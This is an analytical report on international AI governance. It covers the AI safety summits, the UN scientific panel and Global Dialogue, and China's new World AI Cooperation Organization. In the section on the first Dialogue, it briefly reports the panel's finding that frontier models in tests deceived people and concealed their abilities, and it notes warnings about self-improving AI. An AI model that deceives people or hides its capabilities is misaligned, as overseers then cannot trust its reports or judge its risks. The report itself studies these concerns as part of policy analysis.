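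On the second day Britain convened a smaller group for the summit's most practical item, a plan for governments and developers to cooperate on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the EU and ten developers, most of them American. Neither China nor any Chinese company is on the list, so China helped define the problem at Bletchley but had no part in the first joint plan for dealing with it. China's science ministry nevertheless said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023) noted that Britain had not listed him among the "like-minded" participants, that he was missing from the group photograph, and that Britain would not say why. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post gives a compatible account, in which Chinese officials came on both days but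 were not invited to a public meeting on safety and security risks.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. They gave innovation and inclusivity the same prominence as safety, and split the event into a video session for leaders and an in-person meeting for ministers. South Korean officials said beforehand that China would skip the leaders' session but attend the ministers' meeting.

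Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The same ten countries, including the United States, had backed the testing plan at Bletchley. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the declaration mostly repeated what was agreed at Bletchley but added a demand that national approaches to risk be compatible. The same governments also signed a statement of intent on safety science, which led to the network of AI safety institutes.

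The ministers' text went further, with 27 countries and the EU agreeing to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to develop compatible methods of safety testing, Computer Weekly reported. China did not sign, though the United States did. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, names every participating government in its opening. Comparing it with the Bletchley list shows how isolated China was, since only Brazil, China and Ireland had dropped out, and the EU's signature partly covered Ireland. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed, so China was not speaking for developing countries.

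Beijing's reasons can only be inferred. It may have disliked the content, since a government that agrees on thresholds can expect questions about whether its own companies' models exceed them. It may also have objected to joining a process whose inner group had twice met without it. The second reason fits China's usual complaint about exclusive clubs, but it does not explain why China signed at Bletchley, where Britain treated it as a lower-status guest.

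China participated somewhat more on the company side. Sixteen developers from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to FE News, and Zhipu was the Chinese signatory. Zhipu promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk a day before the Chinese government declined to join other governments in defining them. The promise did not commit Beijing, and it gave a young company some standing with foreign customers.

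### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and invited India to co-chair it. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion in private investment in French AI. His government also wanted action on public-interest AI, energy use and jobs. Nine countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and India, founded a new platform for public-interest AI.

China and the United States both sent more senior officials than their signing records would suggest. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who attended as Xi's special representative, far outranked Wu, who had gone to Bletchley. Vice President J.D. Vance led the American delegation. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, spoke at a side event on the science of AI safety with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report. She argued that AI safety governance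 should rise above geopolitics, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the final statement. One of the statement's six numbered paragraphs deals with trust and safety. In it, governments praised Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to information integrity. They did not mention frontier models or catastrophic harm. Their priorities were access, innovation without "market concentration", jobs, sustainability and international cooperation.

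China had several reasons to sign. The signatories supported open models, aid for developing countries, and the planned UN Dialogue and scientific panel. They also named the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as one of the next places to follow up on their commitments. France, Germany, Japan and Australia therefore endorsed the conference five months before Li Qiang used it to propose WAICO. In return, China accepted language on human rights and gender equality, a small concession because the text had no legal force.

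Lists of the Paris summit's signatories differ. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries on the closing day, while Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 61, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Digital Watch lists 57, not counting a duplicate entry for Estonia. Late signatures probably explain some of the difference. Every list includes China and omits the United States and Britain.

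Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement for different reasons. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder national security questions, which was partly a complaint that the text was too weak. Vance, by contrast, warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. He told Europeans to look at AI with optimism and cautioned governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes, a plain reference to China. Washington gave no fuller reason for refusing to sign.

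The American refusal came late in the drafting. The Council of the EU note *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments had the statement, ready for adoption, on February 7, three days before the summit opened and less than three weeks after Trump took office. Much of the preparation took place under Joe Biden, so the new administration turned down a text that its predecessor had been able to influence.

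### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its event the AI Impact Summit and organized it around seven themes, including skills, access to AI resources, energy efficiency and economic growth. It also wanted investment, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, said that India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments during the summit, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). The United States, which sent Kratsios, endorsed the declaration this time, as did China, Britain, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

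The number of countries and organizations backing the New Delhi declaration also grew after the summit's closing day. The first count was 86 countries and two organizations. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later gave a total of 91.

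India won this breadth with a very mild text. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and governments mostly "take note of" India's initiatives, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without endorsing it. The words "safety" and "risk" do not occur. At Bletchley, governments had called it "especially urgent" to better understand the potential risks of frontier AI, while in New Delhi they agreed that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects remains important". The change from "safety" to "security" meant less to China than to Britain, since the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

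The following table sets out who took part and who signed at each summit.

| Summit | Host's emphasis | China | United States | Texts and signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier AI | Vice minister; signed the declaration but had no part in the testing plan | Vice president and commerce secretary; joined both | Declaration: 28 countries and the EU. Testing plan: 10 countries, the EU and 10 developers |
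| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Ministers' session only; signed no government text, though Zhipu joined the company commitments | Signed the leaders' and ministers' texts | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU. Companies: 16 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, public-interest AI, energy and jobs | Vice premier; signed | Vice president; refused | Statement: about 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Britain also refused |
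| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development, access and investment | Endorsed | Head of the White House science office; endorsed | Declaration: 87 countries, the EU and one UN agency |

### Who changed the subject

The host governments were mostly responsible for the summits' shift away from safety. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* argues that each summit reflected its host's character, and the sequence of events supports this. South Korea and Britain added innovation and inclusivity in 2024, while the Biden administration was still promoting safety work abroad. France had finished its statement before Vance arrived. The French and Indian governments each wanted to build an industry and attract investors, and a summit on catastrophic risk would have been poorly suited to announcing data centers.

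China had wanted much of what the later summits discussed. Wu's requests at Bletchley for open technology and a greater role for developing countries resemble parts of the Paris statement. But China was not alone in wanting these things. In Paris, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", and India and several African states had their own reasons to press for access. China also had no part in the Seoul texts that made inclusivity a formal aim. This suggests that China benefited from the change but was only a minor cause of it.

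China also lost something, because the New Delhi declaration includes neither the testing by level of risk nor the permanent human control that Wu had asked for. TC260 wrote more about loss of control in each version of its framework, while the summits Chinese diplomats attended were dropping the subject.

The United States could not have started the move away from the Bletchley agenda, which began under a US administration that favored that agenda, but it may have helped to complete the move. The Paris statement, which Washington refused to endorse, refers to human rights, gender equality, market concentration and the UN's new bodies. The New Delhi declaration, which Washington endorsed, mentions none of these. Governments in New Delhi supported "industry-led voluntary measures" and respect for national sovereignty, both close to what Kratsios argued for at the summit. China also favors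 sovereignty, but the lack of references to the UN went against its stated policy. If either power influenced the final wording, it was more likely the United States.

That evidence is circumstantial. India wanted as many endorsements as possible, and a text acceptable to the United States, China, Russia and Iran would have lost most of its disputed phrases no matter who asked for the cuts. Before the summit, the Council of the EU sent EU governments a revised draft with the number of countries left blank, so there was some negotiation. Who proposed which changes is not public.

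It is unclear how much the shift matters for safety. The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm but did not require any government to test models, and several practical results of the early summits, such as the safety institutes and the scientific report, continued without a summit to support them. The larger loss may be the Seoul ministers' plan for shared risk thresholds. They wanted proposals ready for discussion in France, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds and no date for agreeing on any. China had not joined that plan, so its absence cannot explain why the governments that had joined did not finish the work.

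### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives equal weight to prosperity and trustworthy, safe use. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and states that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit and is working with Switzerland on the Geneva one.

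Swiss President Guy Parmelin said in New Delhi that the 2027 summit in Geneva would focus on AI and international law. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported that he urged smaller nations to organize so that a few major powers do not control AI governance. His warning applies to China as much as to the United States, although China often says something similar.

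Some Swiss politicians want severe risks back on the agenda at the Geneva summit. Members of every parliamentary group have asked the government to put global AI risks at the center of the summit, according to Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026). Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues went further with a motion to use the summit to start negotiations on a binding international agreement on the gravest risks of highly capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported in November that the government shares part of the concern but opposes the motion. Parliament can still pass it over the government's objection.

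The Swiss government's August plans do not name the countries it will invite, but China will very probably be among them. It took part in all four earlier summits, and Swiss officials told ThePrint that they chose the summit's name to express neutrality and inclusiveness (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026). They also want to emphasize fundamental rights, but this need not keep China from signing, since it accepted similar wording in Paris. Negotiating binding rules would be a bigger step for Beijing, which has so far signed only declarations at these summits, and for Washington, which opposes global governance of AI altogether.

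## China and the United Nations process on AI

The host of an AI summit decides whom to invite and which sessions they may join, as the UK did with Chinese officials at Bletchley Park. In the UN General Assembly, all 193 member states have a vote, and developing countries usually speak as a single caucus, "the Group of 77 and China". Chinese officials call the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. The United States helped start the UN's work on AI in 2024 but now objects to most of it.

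### From two resolutions to a panel and a dialogue

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and the other by China. Each country supported the other's resolution. The American one, in March, was on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and had more than 120 co-sponsors. The Chinese one, in July, was on capacity-building and had more than 140.

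Secretary-General António Guterres had meanwhile appointed an advisory body of 39 experts. In September 2024, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, it recommended creating a scientific panel on AI, similar to the bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy meeting that would draw on the panel's work. That month, governments promised in the Global Digital Compact to create both. The compact is a set of commitments on digital technology attached to a broader UN agreement, the Pact for the Future.

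Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details. Many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries emphasized sovereignty and the right of states to shape the panel. In the resulting compromise, the secretary-general proposes the 40 members, the Assembly appoints them, and they serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core demands, above all capacity-building.

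The Assembly adopted the text, resolution 79/325, by consensus on August 26, 2025. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. It did not demand a vote on the AI resolution, although the White House had attacked international AI governance in its Action Plan a month earlier. There is no public explanation for the difference.

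| Date | Step | Who led it | How it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | United States | Without a vote |
| July 2024 | Resolution on AI capacity-building | China | Without a vote |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact, promising a panel and a dialogue | UN members at the Summit of the Future | Without a vote |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating both | Spain and Costa Rica | By consensus |
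| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | Secretary-General | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, in Geneva | El Salvador and Estonia | Co-chairs' summary, with no negotiated text |

### The vote on the panel

The United States had earlier let the matter pass, but it asked for a recorded vote when Guterres's list of experts came before the Assembly on February 12, 2026. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

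Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined a European Union statement welcoming the appointments, so some of the United States' closest partners disagreed with its position. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* shows that two of the experts the United States voted against were Americans.

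The panel can only assess existing research and publish reports, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of overreach. The American concern makes more sense as a worry that negotiators could later turn the panel's findings into shared norms at the UN, where the United States has one vote and many member states are friendly to China.

China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Britain's representative urged the experts to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and settle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

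### What China says and does at the UN

The United States and China stated their positions most sharply in September 2025. At a Security Council debate on September 24, Michael Kratsios of the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called existential risk an "ideological fixation". Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American officials' slogan for their controls on chip exports.

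The UN launched the Dialogue the next day. The US government stayed away, but Microsoft and Meta took part, and Meta encouraged other countries to follow the White House's Action Plan. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) offered five principles: equal sovereignty, international law, multilateralism, a focus on people, and practical action. He wanted states to gradually build a global framework and standards by broad consensus. He also hoped that WAICO and the Dialogue would reinforce each other.

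The English text of Ma's remarks does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", although TC260 had written about preventing loss of control that same month. Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, spoke in similar terms in Geneva in July 2026. He proposed equal rights to AI, cooperation on open-source models and joint work on global governance. He referred to "unforeseen" risks and to balancing development and safety, but he did not mention loss of control or the testing of frontier models. Xi Jinping raised loss of control in Shanghai eleven days later.

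One explanation is that Chinese diplomats at the UN speak mainly to governments that want computers, training and models, and a warning about self-improving AI offers them little. Another is that China's foreign and industry ministries write these speeches, while the most detailed Chinese writing on loss of control comes from the internet regulator's standards committee. In these speeches, China has not asked the UN for anything that would oblige its own developers to test a model or withhold one.

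Ambassador Jia Guide applied the argument about sovereignty to commerce, saying that countries have the right to choose AI products without being coerced to take sides, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This is a promise of diplomatic cover for governments that are considering a Chinese model but worry about Washington's reaction.

### The Group of Friends and the politics of capacity-building

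China also works through the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which it launched with Zambia in late 2024. A "group of friends" at the UN is an informal set of countries that promotes an issue and makes joint statements. Li Lecheng said in Geneva that China would make full use of the group to support developing countries.

Zambia's ambassador read the group's statement, which appears in *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the opening day. Much of it is close to China's own policy. The group said every country has an equal right to design, develop and use AI and to choose its own path. It wanted foreign developers to obey the laws of the countries where people use their products. It also urged states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that violate international law and to protect the stability of supply chains. Export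 controls are an obvious target, although the group named no country.

The group also asked the Dialogue to promote a framework for safety cooperation in which countries share risk assessment tools and test data. This is more specific than anything Ma or Li proposed in his own speech, and it would require sharing by China, where few companies publish any safety results.

It is difficult to judge how much capacity-building China has delivered. Ma cited a Chinese action plan from September 2024, several training programs, and work in health care, farming and disaster warning, but gave no figures for spending or people trained. Participants in the closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize suggested China has helped other countries more through open-weight models than through diplomatic commitments.

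Countries other than China also promote AI capacity building. Saudi Arabia and Kenya initiated a separate UN-supported network of training and research centers. Speaking for the network in Geneva, Senegal's minister listed China, Germany, India and Japan among its members, but not the United States. According to Chen's *AI for good, co-creating the future*, a center linked to Fudan University represents China in the network. Britain told the meeting that its own program supports 13 AI laboratories and is building tools in more than 40 African languages. Developing countries have pressed for this kind of help for their own reasons, and Indonesia's minister summed up her government's position as "capacity before compliance".

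### The United States in Geneva

President Trump had ordered officials to leave several international bodies and cut funding for others, Nextgov notes. Kratsios had restated the policy in New Delhi eight days after the vote on the panel. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, as reported in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Katie Strickland, the adviser from his office, nevertheless went to Geneva and spoke on the second afternoon, in a session where most of the other speakers were ministers.

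Her speech was milder than his. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of that session, she neither attacked the UN nor repeated the rejection of global governance. She presented AI as a source of growth and offered to share American technology with partner countries, partly through bilateral diplomacy. Her one substantial argument on safety was that voluntary cooperation between industry and government is the only approach to AI security agile enough to keep up, because industry knows the state and direction of AI development and government does not.

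Washington takes the same approach at home. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But Strickland's premise can also support the opposite conclusion, because if governments know too little about frontier AI, they need an independent body to inform them even more. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN panel, had told the meeting the day before that most countries cannot yet test or audit these systems.

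### What the first Dialogue produced

More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE. In the more than 1,500 written submissions, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The same split appeared throughout the event.

The co-chairs' summary is closer to the governments' order of priorities. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation, with the UN as a platform. The safety of frontier models is not among them, although safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes. Governments did not negotiate the summary, so it does not commit them to anything.

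The scientific panel was more direct about danger. Its members completed a preliminary report less than five months after their appointment. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, told delegates that there are no known technical guarantees that AI will follow human instructions or laws, and that in tests, frontier models had deceived people and hidden their abilities. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" because all 40 members had to agree on the findings.

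The panel made no policy recommendations, and Bengio told the governments that making them was their job. The experts struggled to keep to this when they spoke. Bengio said he thought the present path was seriously dangerous and that governments needed to wake up. The expert who presented the security findings called for coordinated international standards. Song Haitao, a Chinese member presenting the work on governance, praised China's cooperation with the UN for empowering developing countries, at least in the English interpretation. He was complimenting his own country, one of the two leading AI powers, while presenting findings meant to be independent. American critics of the panel could reasonably cite the remark, though it doesn't show that China influenced the report. The panel's next papers will cover the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work. Capacity-building,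 China's "core issue", does not yet have its own paper.

At the meeting, Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating them, and a pledge by companies to test any AI that children can access. He also promised recommendations for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power. The options he had earlier put to the Assembly for financing capacity-building were all voluntary, so such a fund would depend on donors.

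### Whether a universal forum is too slow and too weak

Critics can point out that almost two years passed between the advisory body's recommendation and the first session, which lasted two days. Ministers had three minutes each before their microphones switched off automatically, which cut off the American speaker and the speaker for the Group of 77 and China. The session ended before some countries on the list could speak. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the ITU, defended the pace by comparing it with the UN's response to the internet, which had been spreading for about a decade before the UN held a world summit on it. The UN has been quick by that standard, but AI companies release new frontier models every few months.

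The complaint about dilution is more serious, because a text that 193 governments can accept will leave out whatever any influential group dislikes. Most governments also have no frontier developer to supervise, so they gain more from a training center than from an agreement on how to evaluate models. Some experts convened by Tanner and colleagues found the Geneva discussion too abstract. They also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

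Supporters of the UN reply that smaller forums leave out most of the people AI will affect. Kenya's minister warned that countries in the Global South would go on using technologies they had no say in shaping and bearing harms that others had created. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) calls for a framework centered on the UN on safety grounds, arguing that data and models cross borders too easily for one country's or region's rules to contain the risks. This argument is strongest for open-weight models. A Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher led the report, which was written for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization.

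The record of the Geneva meeting also shows that some poorer or smaller countries care about how AI is controlled as well as who has access to it. Eswatini's prime minister said that AI systems must not determine their own growth outside human authority, and he called voluntary principles insufficient. Luxembourg's prime minister was ready for binding international rules where voluntary ones fail. Bahrain said it was leading preparatory work for a study of a global AI treaty. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026) reports that several leaders in the final session warned of companies moving toward AI that improves itself, and argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to keep AI from crossing dangerous thresholds.

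Legitimacy alone will not stop a developer, and the UN cannot test a frontier model without the cooperation of the companies and governments that control it. The critics are therefore right about the Dialogue's output so far. They are less convincing about universal bodies in general, because the panel, appointed by the whole General Assembly, described the dangers of frontier AI more plainly than the New Delhi summit's declaration had. One speaker in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate the work of other institutions, like an orchestra's conductor. On that view, smaller groups would develop the tests, and the UN would supply shared evidence and give other countries a say in how to use it.

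The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, possibly on May 3 and 4, alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Guterres, its most prominent advocate, leaves office at the end of 2026. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, so the General Assembly will have to decide whether it continues. The United States can demand a vote on that too, but given February's result, it would probably lose.

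## The World AI Cooperation Organization

While diplomats were arranging the first UN Dialogue, China was founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its own treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai and which China wants to be permanent. WAICO went from a premier's speech to a signed treaty in less than a year, about half the time the UN took to get from its advisory body's recommendations to a first meeting. China could move faster because it needed the consent only of governments that wanted to join, while the UN resolution had to satisfy blocs that disagreed about its purpose.

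### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on July 26, 2025. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. Xi Jinping took up the proposal on November 1, 2025, at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Trump skipped that meeting. In June 2026 officials in Beijing said they were speeding up preparations, and CGTN (2026), China's English-language state broadcaster, presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

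China and 28 other states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, the day before WAIC opened. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers. The ministry names Maxim Oreshkin, a Kremlin official, as Russia's representative, while Российская газета's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) names the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, as the signatory.

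Eight more states signed two weeks later, with less ceremony. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), Brunei and Togo sent ministers to the Foreign Ministry in Beijing, while ambassadors signed for Iran, Sudan, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, and a chargé d'affaires signed for Vietnam. The signer's rank does not change the legal effect of a signature. On November 9, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members but did not name the newest one.

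"Founding member" is so far mostly a political title. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reported that the signing had formally established WAICO, and Xi announced its birth in his speech the next day. Chinese officials were more careful in the details. A report for the state news agency Xinhua, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), called the signing important interim progress and described the agreement as a legal basis for formally establishing the organization. In November, Guo was still talking about a preparatory process and about getting WAICO into operation (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

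The remaining step is ratification by the signatories. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement on November 6. Its decision, in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence with no reservations. China was the first country to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

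Russia's government accepted the agreement twelve days later. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the decree, which also instructs the Foreign Ministry to notify China's government, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026). In treaty law, "acceptance" binds a state just as ratification does. The instruction to notify Beijing suggests that China keeps the official record of which states have consented, a routine job that usually goes to the host. Consent may take longer in countries such as Brazil and South Africa, where parliament normally has to approve a treaty of this kind.

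### What the agreement contains

The agreement sets up WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization outside the UN, although it is supposed to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. The most detailed description of its organs comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards. It describes a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Members commit to respecting national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", a phrase Chinese diplomats often use when they argue against a single set of values for every country.

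孙 and 周 list the subjects of the treaty's articles as purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, but do not describe the decision-making procedure. The table shows what the Foreign Ministry, Xinhua and SESEC report about the treaty and what is missing from their accounts. SESEC cites a copy of the treaty on the website Digital Watch, so a gap in these accounts is not evidence that China is keeping a clause secret.

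| Subject | What the accounts report | Missing from them |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | International cooperation, global governance and "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI | How members will measure progress |
| Membership | Any state can join | Whether existing members must approve a newcomer |
| Council | Takes decisions; may create subsidiary bodies and working groups | How often it meets |
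| Voting | The agreement sets out a procedure | Whether the Council needs consensus or a majority, and whether all votes count equally |
| Secretariat | Carries out the Council's decisions | Who appoints its head |
| Observers | The Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations | What observers may do |
| Funding | Nothing | Who pays, and by what formula |
| Withdrawal | Nothing | How, and how quickly, a member can leave |
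| Entry into force | Nothing | How many states must ratify |

The voting rule would be the best indication of China's power in the organization. If the Council decides by consensus, China cannot impose a decision on Brazil or Indonesia, but any member can block a rule it dislikes, including a safety rule. With a simple majority and one vote each, China would need 19 allies among the 38. Finding them might not be hard, since several members, such as Laos and Pakistan, owe China large debts. If votes were weighted by financial contribution, China could probably control the Council alone. 孙 and 周 report that members will act on the basis of sovereign equality and consultation, which suggests consensus or equal votes.

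Funding could matter as much as votes. A host country often pays a large part of a new organization's early costs, and a state that pays for the staff, training courses and computers has a good deal of influence over them, whatever the voting rule.

The United States or the ITU could follow WAICO's work as observers without joining, if the Council agreed. Companies and research institutes don't qualify as observers under SESEC's description. At the AI summits, by contrast, developers attended alongside governments and made their own commitments. The Council could still bring in companies through its working groups.

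### Safety without duties

Every account of the agreement's aims mentions safety. SESEC's summary lists mitigating risks and promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI among them. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, has similar wording. None of the accounts by the ministry, Xinhua and SESEC describes an article requiring members to test models before release, report incidents or hold back dangerous systems.

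Such an article would also fit badly with China's assurances to governments considering membership. 孙 and 周 report that China tells them membership will bring no "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development and will not affect their cooperation with anyone else. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for constraints that members consider necessary. But the assurance is meant to attract governments that fear regulation, and it resembles Michael Kratsios's promise in New Delhi, when he offered countries American technology and warned them against global rules.

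WAICO's planned work also includes little on safety. Its first priority is capacity-building, through training, joint research and policy exchanges. Second, it will match countries that need AI products and services with those that can supply them, and encourage members to develop open-source software together. Third, it will support the UN, including the Global Digital Compact.

These priorities do not include the technical and ethical guidelines that Ma had expected to come first, and the closest item is a reference to building "policy consensus". Leaving the guidelines out may have made the treaty easier to sign, since a government can accept training courses without worrying about what a future guideline will require. The priorities also leave out the early warning system that Xi asked for in his speech the day after the signing. At the 2025 conference where Li made his proposal, Geoffrey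 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had supported an international consortium to deal with emerging risks, but WAICO's sponsors describe a different kind of organization.

China has a reason not to put a testing requirement in this treaty. Nearly all the frontier developers in WAICO's member states are Chinese, so a rule about frontier models would bind China's companies but not their American competitors. Such a requirement makes more sense in an agreement that includes the United States.

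WAICO could still do useful safety work without one. Most members will use other countries' models, and they need to know whether a model they have downloaded gives dangerous answers in Swahili or Bahasa Indonesia, or can be used to attack a hospital network. A working group could share tests and incident reports. China's Group of Friends at the UN has already asked for shared risk assessment tools, and the Council can apparently create such a working group at any time.

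### Who joined, and how much of the world they represent

SESEC lists 37 members by region and cites an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that they account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. Readers can check the population claim against the UN's estimates for 2025, rounded here to the nearest ten million.

| Group | Members | Population (millions) | Share of world population |
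|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 1,420 | 17% |
| Rest of Asia, including Russia | 15 | 1,080 | 13% |
| Africa | 13 | 550 | 7% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 260 | 3% |
| Europe | 3 | 20 | Under 1% |
| Total | 37 | 3,330 | 40% |

The 37 countries have about 3.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 40%, which is almost 800 million short of half. The missing 38th country could close that gap only if it were India. The 37 countries cover about 57 million square kilometers, a little over 42% of the world's land outside Antarctica, and Russia alone accounts for 17 million of that.

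The 36 members other than China have less than a quarter of the world's people. About two-fifths of those people live in Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil. Dominica, a Caribbean island with around 70,000 inhabitants, is a founding member, as China is.

The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counted ten African states at the signing, and Sudan, Tanzania and Togo joined later. Africa therefore supplies 13 of WAICO's 37 members, or 35%, which is more than its 28% share of UN membership. But three-quarters of Africa's 54 states have not joined, including Nigeria, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Ethiopia is the only one of the continent's four most populous countries that has.

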